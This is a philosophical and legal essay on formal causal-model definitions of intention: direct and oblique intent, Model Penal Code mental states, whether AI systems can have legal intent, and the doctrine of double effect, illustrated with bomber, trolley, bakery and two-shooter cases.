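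The ruling left some doubt about whether foresight of a virtual certainty is a kind of intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn said that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". But although the ruling bars a jury from inferring intention without such foresight, it may not require the jury to infer intention when the foresight is present. The commentary *Woollin: More on Foresight and All That* reads an earlier case, *Moloney*, as treating foresight only as evidence, except where the defendant saw the result as inevitable. If foresight is a kind of intention, a formal version of the rule can define that kind with a probability threshold, but if it is only evidence, the threshold just determines when the jury may consider whether the defendant intended the result.

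The *Woollin* direction also fails to cover someone who plants an unreliable bomb on a plane, since he can truthfully say that the passengers' deaths were far from certain. A draft clause from the Law Commission, which proposes reforms to English law, covers this case. Under the clause, a defendant intends a result that isn't his purpose if he knows that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events" if he achieved his purpose. Ashton notes that the Commission concluded in 2015 that reforming the law on violent offences didn't require a definition of intention.

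### The bomb on the plane

The unreliable bomb is a variation on the Law Commission's example. A plane's owner plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes, though their deaths are not his purpose. Ashton uses the case to explain why knowledge has to be enough for serious crimes. Otherwise anyone accused of killing could plead, as the owner truthfully could, that he had another aim and the death was only a side effect.

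In Ashton's model, the owner can plant the bomb or go shopping. The explosion causes both the insurance payout and the deaths. The payout is worth 100 to him and shopping is worth 1. Ashton gives the deaths an unspecified negative value; suppose it is −10.

| Owner's action | Guaranteed | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plants the bomb | Nothing | 90 |
| Goes shopping | Nothing | 1 |
| Goes shopping | The payout | 101 |
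| Goes shopping | The explosion | 91 |
| Goes shopping | The deaths | −9 |

If either the payout or the explosion were certain whatever the owner did, shopping would be better than planting the bomb. He therefore intends the payout, and the explosion as a means to it. Making the deaths certain would not make shopping better, so they are a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

Ashton gets the same result from the older definition of Kleiman-Weiner and others, which depends on whether the agent's best choice changes when an outcome is blocked. The owner would do better to go shopping if the insurer could not pay or the plane could not explode, but he would still plant the bomb if the passengers could not die.

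The law treats the explosion the same way. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which the defendant bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he intended to corrupt a public official because doing so was his means of exposing corruption. For the deaths, however, the law reaches a result that no version of the counterfactual test can give.

### Ashton's definition of oblique intent

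Ashton therefore adds a second definition alongside the counterfactual one. Suppose an agent does *a* intending some result. It obliquely intends a separate result, at a confidence level C between 0 and 1, if either:

(a) Pr(side effect, if the agent does *a*) > C; or

(b) Pr(side effect, if the agent does *a* and the intended result occurs) > C.

Condition (a) is close to the *Woollin* direction, and condition (b) is close to the Law Commission's clause. Ashton uses the example of a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding to show why (b) is needed. The passengers have the same low chance of dying, so (a) fails for any reasonable C. But the owner gets his payout only if the plane explodes and the passengers die, so the probability in (b) is 1 and he obliquely intends their deaths whatever the value of C.

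With the figures above, planting even this bomb has a higher expected value for the owner (0.015 × 90 = 1.35) than shopping (1). Under the *Model Penal Code*, however, he would not count as killing the passengers knowingly, because that requires practical certainty that his conduct will cause their deaths, and the Code has no equivalent of (b). A prosecutor would probably have to argue that he was reckless, or that blowing up an occupied plane can't be separated from killing the people in it.

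Neither condition refers to the agent's utilities, so a court could establish oblique intent without finding out exactly what the agent wanted, as long as the agent wanted something else. Ashton expects this to be useful for algorithms, which seem more likely to do harm as a side effect than to aim at it.

The definition is too broad in other ways. It doesn't require the agent to cause the side effect, so it implies that the bomber obliquely intends the sun to rise tomorrow. Ashton's less formal version does require causation, and the formal one should too. The formal definition also implies that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton admits is slightly strange.

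The lawyer J. C. Smith described a harder case, in which a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill. Smith proposed that a person should not count as obliquely intending a result that it is their purpose to avoid. Ashton's definition excludes any variable the agent directly intended to affect, so the father does not obliquely intend the injury if one variable records whether the child is unhurt, injured or dead. If injury and survival are separate variables, he does obliquely intend it, and although the law can still excuse him, the harm would be intentional.

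Ashton's separate attempt to define direct intent without utilities is less successful. In the 2021 version, an agent directly intends a result if the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that its action might cause the result, and aimed at the result. An agent counts as aiming at a result if some other available action was less likely to cause it. Shopping was less likely to kill the passengers than planting a bomb, so under this definition the owner aimed at their deaths and directly intended them. This removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent. Ashton defends the condition by saying that courts infer aims from choices, such as firing a loaded gun at someone's head. That is a good reason to treat such choices as evidence of an aim, but it doesn't justify defining an aim that way.

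### The seven requirements

Ashton also lists requirements that a definition of intent for algorithms should meet. The 2021 version had twelve, and Ward and colleagues discuss a later list of seven. They say that their 2024 definition meets all seven except the one about side effects, and that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definitions fail several that theirs meets. The table gives a separate assessment, based on the published definitions.

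| Requirement | 2018 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent foresaw that its action could cause the result | Partly | Yes |
| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | Yes | Mostly |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what was foreseeable and what causes what | Yes | Yes |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes | Yes, across all settings |
| An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means | Usually | Usually |
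| Agents can indirectly intend side effects | No | No |
| Agents intend the results of future actions only if committed to them | Not as stated | In a limited sense |

Ward and colleagues seem to criticize the earlier definition too harshly. It allows an agent to intend things it can't influence, as with the recommender's sleeping user. But it uses the agent's own probabilities, and it covers failed attempts and outcomes the agent thinks unlikely. It considers only a single action, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that extending it to sequences of actions would not change the framework.

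The 2024 definition also meets two of the requirements less reliably than Ward and colleagues suggest. It can fail to count an unlikely result as intended when a likelier one is reason enough to act, as with the surgeon who had a 5 per cent chance of achieving a complete cure. Whether it meets the requirement about means can depend on how we draw the model. Suppose the plane's owner dislikes shopping and values it at −5. Shopping with the explosion guaranteed is then worth 85, less than the 90 he gets from planting the bomb, while shopping with the payout guaranteed is worth 95. Under the definition, he still intends the explosion, but only when it is paired with a second aim, avoiding the shops. If the model had no variable for that aim and attached the −5 to his choice instead, he could count as intending the payout but not the explosion that brings it about. The 2018 definition has the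 same weakness.

English law on attempts supports the requirements about belief and success. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, courts judge a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, so the bomber is guilty of an attempt even if undercover police sold him a fake bomb. The same principle can help a defendant. In *Taaffe*, a man imported cannabis thinking it was currency, which he wrongly believed was illegal to import. Since importing currency was legal, the court did not find him guilty.

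Conditional plans fit the 2024 definition particularly well. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had no intention to kill, because he would have killed the drivers only if they refused to give up their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. His policy specified what he would do in each setting, and in the settings where a driver refused, killing the driver was his means of getting the car. Under the definition, he would therefore intend to kill in those settings, even if every driver handed over the keys.

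### Matching the categories to formal conditions

The Code's four categories correspond roughly to different questions about a causal model.

| Category | Formal condition | Whose standard applies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | If the result were guaranteed, some alternative would be at least as good | The agent's beliefs and utilities |
| Knowledge | The agent's probability of causing the result is above a threshold | The agent's beliefs |
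| Recklessness | The agent gives the result a substantial probability and acts without adequate justification | The agent's beliefs about the risk; society's view of what justifies it |
| Negligence | The agent should have given the result a substantial probability | What the agent ought to have believed |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of an agent's degree of blameworthiness contains the idea needed to formalize negligence. They describe a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings that came with it. They judge him using the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. This changes only the doctor's probabilities and leaves the causal model the same.

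Purpose fits the counterfactual test well when it concerns results, but the Code also applies the term to circumstances. A person acts purposely with respect to a circumstance if he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. A man who hits someone he knows is a police officer meets this condition even if her job has nothing to do with why he hit her. The counterfactual test would miss this case because it concerns reasons for acting.

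Knowledge is difficult to define formally because nobody has said how certain "practically certain" is. Ashton leaves the threshold, C, open. Any value creates an abrupt cutoff. If C were 0.95, a killer who put the chance of death at 0.94 would not count as knowing that he would kill. The standard can also differ between results and circumstances. Justia's *2020 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2020) requires practical certainty about a result but only awareness of a "high probability" that a circumstance exists.

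No single probability threshold could define recklessness because, as Ashton points out, a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is not the same as a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone. Automation makes even small risks add up. A program with a 0.1 per cent risk of causing harm each time it acts has about a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once in 1,000 independent runs. It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent that maximises expected utility to disregard a risk, since it may have counted the risk and decided that it was worth taking. Such an agent is reckless because other people would reject its valuation, and we can't tell that from the agent's own utilities.

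Negligence requires a standard for what the agent should have believed, and people are poor judges of what an algorithm should know. Ashton discusses a proposal to ask what would be reasonable given current technology, which would make courts depend on experts.

The formal conditions also lack the ordering that the law relies on. Ashton describes the legal hierarchy as one in which anyone who acts with direct intent also acts recklessly. But the assassin who shoots from very far away acts purposely even if his chance of a hit is too low to be the substantial risk that recklessness requires. A formal version of the law would need a rule that purpose is enough wherever the law requires only a lower category.

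### Whether AI systems can have legal intent

No AI system is a legal person, so none can commit a crime. Someone who deliberately uses a program to commit one is as guilty as if he had used any other tool. Guilt is harder to assign when a program learns a criminal method that nobody told it to use. As Ashton explains, its owner may not have intended the crime, and he can't be an accomplice, because an accomplice has to help someone else commit an offence.

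The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, whose work Ashton summarises, identifies a further problem with offences that depend on a person's reasons. Placing orders in a financial market is spoofing, for example, only if the trader intends to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In other areas of law, the plaintiff must show intent before a case can proceed. Under *Washington v. Davis*, a law with a racially discriminatory effect is unconstitutional only if its makers adopted it for that purpose. It is hard to see how a court would apply such a test to an automated decision.

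Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should regard AI programs as risky agents without intentions. As Gervais and Nay summarise their view in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), the law can either ascribe an intention to such agents or hold the actors involved to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. The second method avoids arguments about a program's intentions, but it doesn't by itself solve Bathaee's problem, because a spoofing charge requires more than an unreasonable order.

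Gervais and Nay argue that AI systems can have intentions in a sense that matters to the law, because legal intent has never simply described what is in somebody's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the court held a man to a contract to sell his farm, though he claimed he was joking, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. American statutes recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review, and the decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, while holding the people behind it responsible and without making the system a legal person.

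Their argument is stronger for contracts than for crimes. Contract law looks at outward behaviour because other people rely on it, and this reason applies whether or not the seller has a mind. Criminal law uses intent to decide how much blame somebody deserves, so ascribing a program's aim to an owner who knew nothing about it would need a separate justification. Ashton also mentions an objection to the comparison with corporations, that companies consist of people who do have intentions.

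Abbott and Sarch go further, tentatively suggesting that an AI system could have a guilty mind if it pursued its goals in ways it knew would break the law. Lagioia and Sartor reach a similar conclusion for systems with beliefs, desires and intentions of the kind Bratman describes. They discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a Swiss art project that bought random items online, including Ecstasy tablets. The prosecutor dropped the matter once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs. A program that buys at random would be a poor candidate for a guilty mind in any case, because it has no reason to choose one item over another.

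Courts have so far not needed to decide whether a program can have intentions of its own. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The programs were deterministic, so the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the code. It's unclear what a court would do with a program that had learned its own strategy. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a death that the plaintiff blamed on a chatbot. Gervais and Nay cite it as an example of courts starting to analyse AI systems in terms of product design and foreseeable use, which does not require the chatbot to have intended anything.

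A formal definition could still provide evidence in a case like spoofing. If a trading program would stop placing and cancelling orders once the price was certain to move anyway, moving the price was its reason for placing them. But this would not settle whom to punish. Evidence of knowledge may also be hard to get, because some agents learn without a model of their environment. Ashton notes that an algorithm might escape a finding of intent by misjudging how likely a result is. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but applying that rule to an algorithm would require showing that its ignorance was deliberate.

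## Foreseen side effects and the choice of description

Criminal law often punishes people for harm they knowingly cause, even if they weren't aiming at it. An older tradition in ethics gives more weight to the aim. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.

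The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. Joseph Mangan gave the doctrine four conditions in 1949:

- the act itself is good or at least indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
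- there is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

Many versions of the doctrine of double effect also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. Traditional Catholic versions absolutely prohibit killing innocent people as a means, while some secular versions require only a stronger justification for harm caused as a means than for harm caused as a side effect. No version permits harm just because nobody intended it. For example, a doctor can't justify treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine by saying that he merely foresaw the death.

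The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. The strategic bomber destroys an enemy factory, foreseeing that the bombs will kill nearby civilians. The terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* credits the familiar version to Bratman, who drew on Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett.

Suppose victory is worth 10 to each pilot, the deaths are worth −3 and flying costs 1, so either raid is worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. If the civilians were certain to die anyway, the strategic bomber would still fly, because staying on the ground would be worth −3. The terror bomber would stay on the ground, because the deaths would bring victory without the raid, and that outcome is worth 10 − 3 = 7. By the counterfactual test, only the terror bomber intends the deaths.

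### Whether intention affects what is permissible

The two pilots kill the same number of people, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference in their intentions affects what they are morally permitted to do. McMahan (2009) says in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that most moral philosophers once thought it did, but that this is probably now a minority view.

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot asking whether he may bomb a military site next to a children's hospital. She argues that it would be very odd to tell him to look inward and find out what he would be intending. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the war and the children, which are the same whatever he intends.

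McMahan replies that a pilot who cares about doing right will usually decide whether the raid is permissible before he forms an intention, so he has no intention to look for yet. A pilot who already plans to kill the children to terrorise the enemy may be asking whether he is permitted to bomb for that reason, and the answer is no. Thomson could agree that this is a terrible reason and still say that the raid itself is permissible. T. M. Scanlon takes roughly this position. On his view, a bad intention shows what is wrong with the agent's deliberation but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

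The philosopher Warren Quinn defended the doctrine by arguing that victims' rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm. Frances Kamm objects that the victims can't point to anything affecting them that makes the terror bomber's raid worse. McMahan answers that the distinction between killing and letting die, which Kamm and Thomson accept, faces the same objection. Suppose a murderer is about to kill a man, and you could save him only by breaking several of your own bones. You may let him die, but it seems you may not shoot him yourself to keep his organs fit for transplant, even though he would be no worse off. The example weakens Kamm's objection by suggesting that how an agent brings about a death can matter even when it makes no difference to the victim, but it doesn't show that intention matters in the same way.

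Critics of the doctrine also need another way to distinguish terrorism from a just war that kills civilians, and they can appeal to other duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that humanitarian law requires armies to take precautions and, where possible, to warn civilians before an attack, and that the usual story of the strategic bomber mentions no such warning. But these duties don't distinguish a terror bomber from a strategic bomber if both have taken the same precautions.

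Intention matters however this dispute is resolved, because it helps predict what each pilot will do when circumstances change. If the civilians had left the city, the strategic bomber would still fly, for a gain of 9, but the terror bomber would stay at home or look for civilians elsewhere.

### The looping trolley

The distinction is harder to apply when a harm is closely connected to the means. In the basic trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the looping version, the side track rejoins the main track before reaching the five, so they survive only if hitting the man stops the trolley. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this version.

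Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner model the loop with three variables: the trolley hits the man, the man dies, and the trolley stops before reaching the five. The hit causes both the death and the stop. Suppose the bystander values the five lives at 5, the man's death at −1 and the act of pulling the lever at −0.1. The total value of pulling is then 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9. The table gives the value of not pulling.

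| Fixed as under pulling | Not pulling |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The hit | 4 |
| The death | −1 |
| The stop | 5 |

Fixing the hit or the stop makes not pulling better than pulling, so the bystander intends both. The death is a side effect because fixing it alone does not save the five, and fixing the hit or the stop makes not pulling better without also fixing the death.

Now suppose we merge the hit and the death into one variable, "the man dies", which causes the trolley to stop. If we hold the death fixed, the five survive even if the bystander doesn't pull, so not pulling is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The bystander now intends the death, although the tracks, their values and the choice are unchanged. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same two answers. In the basic version of the problem, where the five are safe as soon as the trolley changes track, the death is a side effect in both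 models.

Merging variables can also hide something that an agent wants for its own sake. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student can study to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each add 10, so she gets 19 if she studies. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and she would get 20 without studying. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get 10 without studying. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to remove her reason to study, so she counts as not intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and move the grades' value of 10 to it. She would now get 20 without studying if the accomplishment and the job were both guaranteed, but only 10 if just one of them were, so she counts as intending both.

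### The problem of closeness

Philosophers knew about the difficulty in the trolley case long before anyone modelled it. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's story of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him as flood water rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thinks it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. But she admits the problem of closeness, which is that it is hard to say how close a result has to be to someone's aim before it counts as part of the aim.

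Bennett raised the same problem for the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still have worked if they all came back to life afterwards. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) calls a pilot who intends only that they seem dead a "sophisticated" terror bomber. Such a case threatens humanitarian law's distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing, which the doctrine is supposed to justify.

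McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine would condemn very few killings on what he calls the narrow conception of an intended means. On this conception, people intend only what they believe is strictly necessary for their ends, under the description that makes it necessary, and hardly anyone strictly needs another person to be dead.

The counterfactual test sometimes differs from the narrow conception. Bennett's argument shows that the bomber's plan does not require the civilians' deaths, but the test still implies that he intends them, because guaranteeing them would remove his reason to act. If the civilians were dead, they would also appear dead, and the enemy would surrender. Duff's test implies that he does not intend the deaths. On that test, people intend the effects whose absence would make their action a failure, and the bomber's plan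 would succeed even if everyone survived unseen in deep shelters.

The table applies the counterfactual test to several cases of this kind, including two new ones. In the first, which Quinn attributes to David Lewis, the enemy's leaders watch from so far away that only the explosion over the city convinces them, an instant before anyone dies. In the second, from McMahan, someone can stop a potentially lethal attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range.

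| Case | What happens if the death is guaranteed and the agent does nothing | Death intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's bomber | The enemy sees the dead and surrenders | Yes |
| Lewis's bomber | The leaders see no explosion and fight on | No |
| The explorers | The dead man still blocks the cave | No |
| The looping trolley | The trolley kills the five | No |
| The flame-thrower | The attacker drops dead and the attack ends | Yes |

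These answers are clear, but a defender of the doctrine would not want all of them. The explorers do not count as intending to kill, by the argument that Foot found ridiculous. Neither does Lewis's bomber, though he seems as bad as Bennett's. The person with the flame-thrower does count as intending to kill, although McMahan finds it plausible that she intends only to stop the attack, much as Aquinas thought.

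### Proposed repairs

One response is that blowing the man up and killing him are the same event, so anyone who intends one intends the other. McMahan points out that people can intend something under one description and not under another. A bomber who doesn't know that his cousins are among the civilians intends to bomb the civilians but not to bomb his cousins. But the explorers know that the explosion will kill the man, so ignorance can't explain why they would intend to blow him up but not to kill him.

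Foot suggests treating whatever is close enough to the aim as part of it. McMahan objects that a rule broad enough to cover Bennett's bomber may also cover the person with the flame-thrower, whom the doctrine was meant to excuse. Nobody has found a measure of closeness that gives the right answer in both cases.

Quinn tried to avoid measuring closeness. His version of the doctrine asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and whether they are harmed as a result. He calls this direct agency, and thinks it needs a stronger justification than other ways of causing the same harm, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. Direct agency includes Bennett's bomber, who means his bombs to hit the civilians; the explorers, who mean to blast the man out of the cave; and the bystander in the looping case, who means the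 trolley to hit the man. It excludes the strategic bomber and the bystander in the basic trolley problem, because they have no use for their victims.

This proposal suits a causal model fairly well. We can look for an intended variable that describes what happens to the victim and check whether it leads to the harm. In the looping case, the hit meets both conditions, and we can keep it separate from the death. But we can't use the model to determine which variables describe something that happens to the victim. Quinn says that Lewis's bomber involves the civilians by exploding bombs over them. Fischer and colleagues change the case so that an optical illusion produced by the plane's final approach convinces the leaders, and the bombs then drop automatically. The bomber no longer needs anything to happen to the civilians, so his agency is indirect, but the raid seems no easier to justify.

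Fischer and colleagues also describe a bomb that threatens some valuable library books. In one version we send Mary, who suspects nothing, to carry the bomb away from the books, knowing that it will probably kill her. In another we carry it away ourselves and leave it on the table where she is working. Quinn's account implies that the first needs a stronger justification, because it involves using Mary, but Fischer and colleagues think the two are equally hard to justify. This example is less convincing than the optical illusion, because killing someone to save books is so obviously wrong that we may not notice if one way of doing it is slightly worse.

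McMahan raises a different objection, to a restriction Quinn placed on his principle. Quinn applied it only to acts that would violate a right whatever the agent intended. This excludes cases like summoning someone for jury duty, which deliberately involves her in something that restricts her liberty but isn't wrong. McMahan imagines two people who each send a rich uncle out into a storm to close the car windows. Each uncle has a one-in-a-million chance of being struck by lightning, and each is struck. The first person wanted the windows closed, while the second wanted the inheritance and hoped for the lightning. Neither request violates a right, so Quinn's restricted principle doesn't distinguish them. The counterfactual test does, because only the second person would have lost the reason to ask if the uncle were certain to die anyway.

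Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reply concerns the model rather than the doctrine. They accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and they say it is appropriate to merge the hit and the death into one variable if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This makes sense if the model is supposed to describe the agent's own view of the world, since someone who has never separated two outcomes can hardly aim at one without the other.

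The reply is a weak solution to the closeness problem, though. Almost anyone can imagine a person surviving a collision with a trolley, so the merged model would rarely apply. A bomber who had read Bennett could easily distinguish death from apparent death, and so would have an excuse that a less thoughtful bomber lacked. The reply can also lead us to condemn the wrong person. A strategic bomber who couldn't imagine destroying the factory without killing its neighbours would have one variable for both results. If that combined result were guaranteed, he would have no need to fly, so he would count as intending the deaths.

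It would be more consistent to give two outcomes separate variables whenever the agent would care if one occurred without the other. The bystander would much prefer the man to be hit and survive, so the hit and the death would get separate variables. But this takes us back towards the narrow conception, on which the death is a side effect. We then have to accept that an agent can intend a terrible injury without intending the death it is certain to cause. This is tolerable in law, because oblique intent also covers what the agent knew. Double effect relies on the distinction between intention and knowledge, so its defenders also need something like Quinn's principle.

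### Welcome extras

An agent can also welcome a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner change the basic trolley problem so that the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. They say that a bystander who pulls the lever now intends both to save the five and kill the man. With each life worth 1, pulling is worth 5 + 10 − 1 − 0.1 = 13.9. Not pulling is worth 5 if the five are guaranteed to survive, 9 if the man is guaranteed to die, and 14 if both are guaranteed. Not pulling is better only when both are guaranteed, so the bystander intends both. This seems right when the extra benefit is so large.

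Small benefits give stranger results. Suppose a woman walks to a bakery to collect a birthday cake, worth 10 to her, and the bakery also gives her a free coffee, worth 0.5. Staying at home is worth 10 if she is guaranteed the cake anyway, 0.5 if the coffee, and 10.5 if both. The weather affects the cost of the walk but not these values.

| Weather | Cost of walking | Value of going | What she intends to get |
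|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.2 | 10.3 | The cake and the coffee |
| Rain | 1 | 9.5 | The cake |
| Blizzard | 10.2 | 0.3 | The cake and the coffee |

In the rain, a guaranteed cake would keep her at home, since 10 is more than 9.5. The cake forms a minimal set by itself, and the coffee is a side effect. On a dry day, a guaranteed cake would not be quite enough, because 10 is less than 10.3. Only a guarantee of both would keep her at home, so she intends both. The coffee becomes a side effect once the walk's disutility is at least as great as the coffee's value. In a blizzard, she intends the coffee again, because the cake alone would no longer justify the walk, and a guarantee of either the cake or the coffee would keep her at home.

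The blizzard result is the easiest to defend, because the coffee is what makes the walk worth the trouble. The other two results also have some merit. If the cake were already at home, she would still go out for the coffee on a dry day but not in the rain, and the test correctly reflects this difference in what would move her to act. People weigh an action's drawbacks when they choose, so it isn't surprising that the drawbacks affect which benefits are reason enough to act.

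Still, it seems odd that rain could change what she is trying to get from the same trip to the same bakery. The problem is worse when we combine the definition with the doctrine of double effect. Suppose destroying a factory is worth 10 to a strategic bomber, and the civilian deaths are worth 0.5 because he slightly enjoys the thought of them. If the flight has a disutility of 1 for him, the definition implies that he doesn't intend the deaths. If a safer plane reduces the disutility to 0.2, it implies that he does, and the doctrine condemns a raid that it might have permitted in a more dangerous plane. A defender could reply that with the safer plane he would fly just to kill the civilians, even if the factory had already been destroyed. That difference is real and alarming, but his attitude to their deaths is the same in both planes.

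The cost matters so much partly because we have compared each act only with doing nothing. Suppose another bakery, equally far away, sells the same cake without the coffee. Going there is worth 0.5 less in any weather, and guaranteeing the coffee would make the two trips equally good. Ward and colleagues' definition, which tests each alternative separately, then implies that she intends both the cake and the coffee, whatever the weather. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives an unwanted result on a dry day: she intends only the coffee, because with the second bakery added, the coffee is enough by itself and the cake is not.

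For the bomber, the corresponding alternative is an equally costly raid that destroys the factory without killing anyone. Double effect already supports including it, because an agent who can achieve the good effect without the harm is supposed to do so. A bomber who turns down this raid to gain the extra 0.5 intends the deaths, however much the flight costs. If no such raid is available, we can only compare the bombing with staying on the ground, and the verdict still depends on the cost of the flight.

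## Outcomes that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual test asks us to imagine that an outcome would happen without the agent's action. In some cases it really would have happened, and in others the agent had more reasons to act than it needed. Three kinds of case cause different problems:

- Surplus motives: one act has several results, and each would have been reason enough to act.
- Simultaneous causes: two acts produce one result together, and either would have been enough.
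- Preemption: one act produces the result, and a backup would have produced it otherwise.

Surplus motives and simultaneous causes are both forms of overdetermination. In preemption, only one cause produces the result, but the result would still have occurred without the agent's act.

### The student's exam

Louis had surplus motives when he wanted both Rufus and Sibella dead. Neither death caused the other, so considering them together was enough to show that he intended both. The student who studies for an exam also has two motives, good grades and a job, each worth 10 to her, but the good grades will get her the job. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she intends to get the job only once the model has a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment. Sander Beckers suggested the example to them and pointed out the problem with the original model.

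Studying costs her 1, so it is worth 19 to her. The table gives the value of not studying in each model.

| Guaranteed without studying | Original model | Model with accomplishment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The job | 10 | 10 |
| The grades | 20 | 20 |
| The accomplishment | Not in the model | 10 |
| The accomplishment and the job | Not in the model | 20 |

In the original model, any working set that includes the job must also include the grades. The grades are enough alone, so such a set is not minimal. In the second model, the value of 10 moves from the grades to the accomplishment, which does not lead to the job. The accomplishment and the job therefore form a minimal set, like Louis's two victims. The grades are still a minimal set by themselves, so she intends all three.

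The second model is also more stable when the effort of studying changes. Suppose that effort reduces her utility by 12. Studying then has a net value of 8, and a guaranteed job would be enough to stop her, so she intends to get the job even in the original model. That model therefore implies that a student who finds the exam exhausting is studying for a job, while one who finds it easy is not. With the extra variable, she intends to get the job whenever the effort reduces her utility by less than 20, which is the most she would accept.

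This remedy requires something that the student values and that could in principle occur without the grades, such as a feeling of accomplishment. But she might value having good grades regardless of how she feels about them, and then there would be nothing to separate from the grades. We could instead guarantee the grades while preventing them from leading to the job. Not studying would then be worth only 10, and she would intend both the grades and the job. However, the same rule would prevent a guaranteed supply of coffee beans from leading to coffee, so the coffee robot would no longer intend to get the beans. The definition can count means as intended only if guaranteed outcomes still have their effects, but in the student's case those effects prevent it from identifying one of her ends.

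### Two shooters

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses a case from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. Two assassins shoot the same victim, and both bullets pierce his heart at the same moment. Neither assassin could have saved him by not shooting, but each is clearly responsible for his death.

To apply the definitions, suppose one of the shooters never misses, values the death at 10 and loses 0.5 by firing. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will miss.

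| What he does | Other shooter hits | Other shooter misses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Holds fire | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Holds fire, with the death guaranteed if the other misses | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The shooter does better to fire. By the 2018 definition, he intends the death, because guaranteeing it would make holding fire worth 10. By Ward and colleagues' definition, we need to guarantee the death only in the setting where his partner misses, since the victim dies anyway if the partner hits. The shooter therefore intentionally causes the death only if his partner misses.

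The obvious objection is that the shooter can't tell which setting he is in. He aims at the same man for the same reason either way, yet the definition implies that nine times out of ten he did not intentionally cause the death. If the other shooter has the same beliefs and values, the definition implies that when both bullets hit, neither shooter intentionally killed the man, even though both wanted him dead and shot him.

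Duff's test, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* quotes, avoids this result because the shooter would see his shot as a failure if the victim survived, whatever his partner did. The test is less helpful with surplus motives. If the student got good grades but no job, her work would still have been worth 9 to her, so she would hardly see it as a failure.

One could reply that the narrower answer correctly describes why he fires. If asked why he fires when his partner is such a good shot, he would say "in case he misses". If the chance of his partner missing were below 5 per cent, he would not fire. Someone who fires even though he is certain the victim will die anyway must have another reason, such as a fee for taking part or a wish to be one of the killers, and we can add a variable for that.

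This explains his choice, but we also need to say what he did when both bullets hit. Across all the settings he considers possible, he intends the victim to die. Whether his shot caused the death in the setting that occurred is a separate question. Under the definition of actual cause that Ward and colleagues use, it did not, at least not by itself, because the victim would have died without it and holding other facts fixed doesn't change this. Halpern treats the two shots together as the cause and each one as "part of a cause", and notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes in this sense. A test proposed by the legal scholar Wright, which Beckers also discusses, counts each shot as a cause in itself. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, and either shot is sufficient alone. On Halpern's approach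 or Wright's, we can say that the shooter intended the death and helped to cause it.

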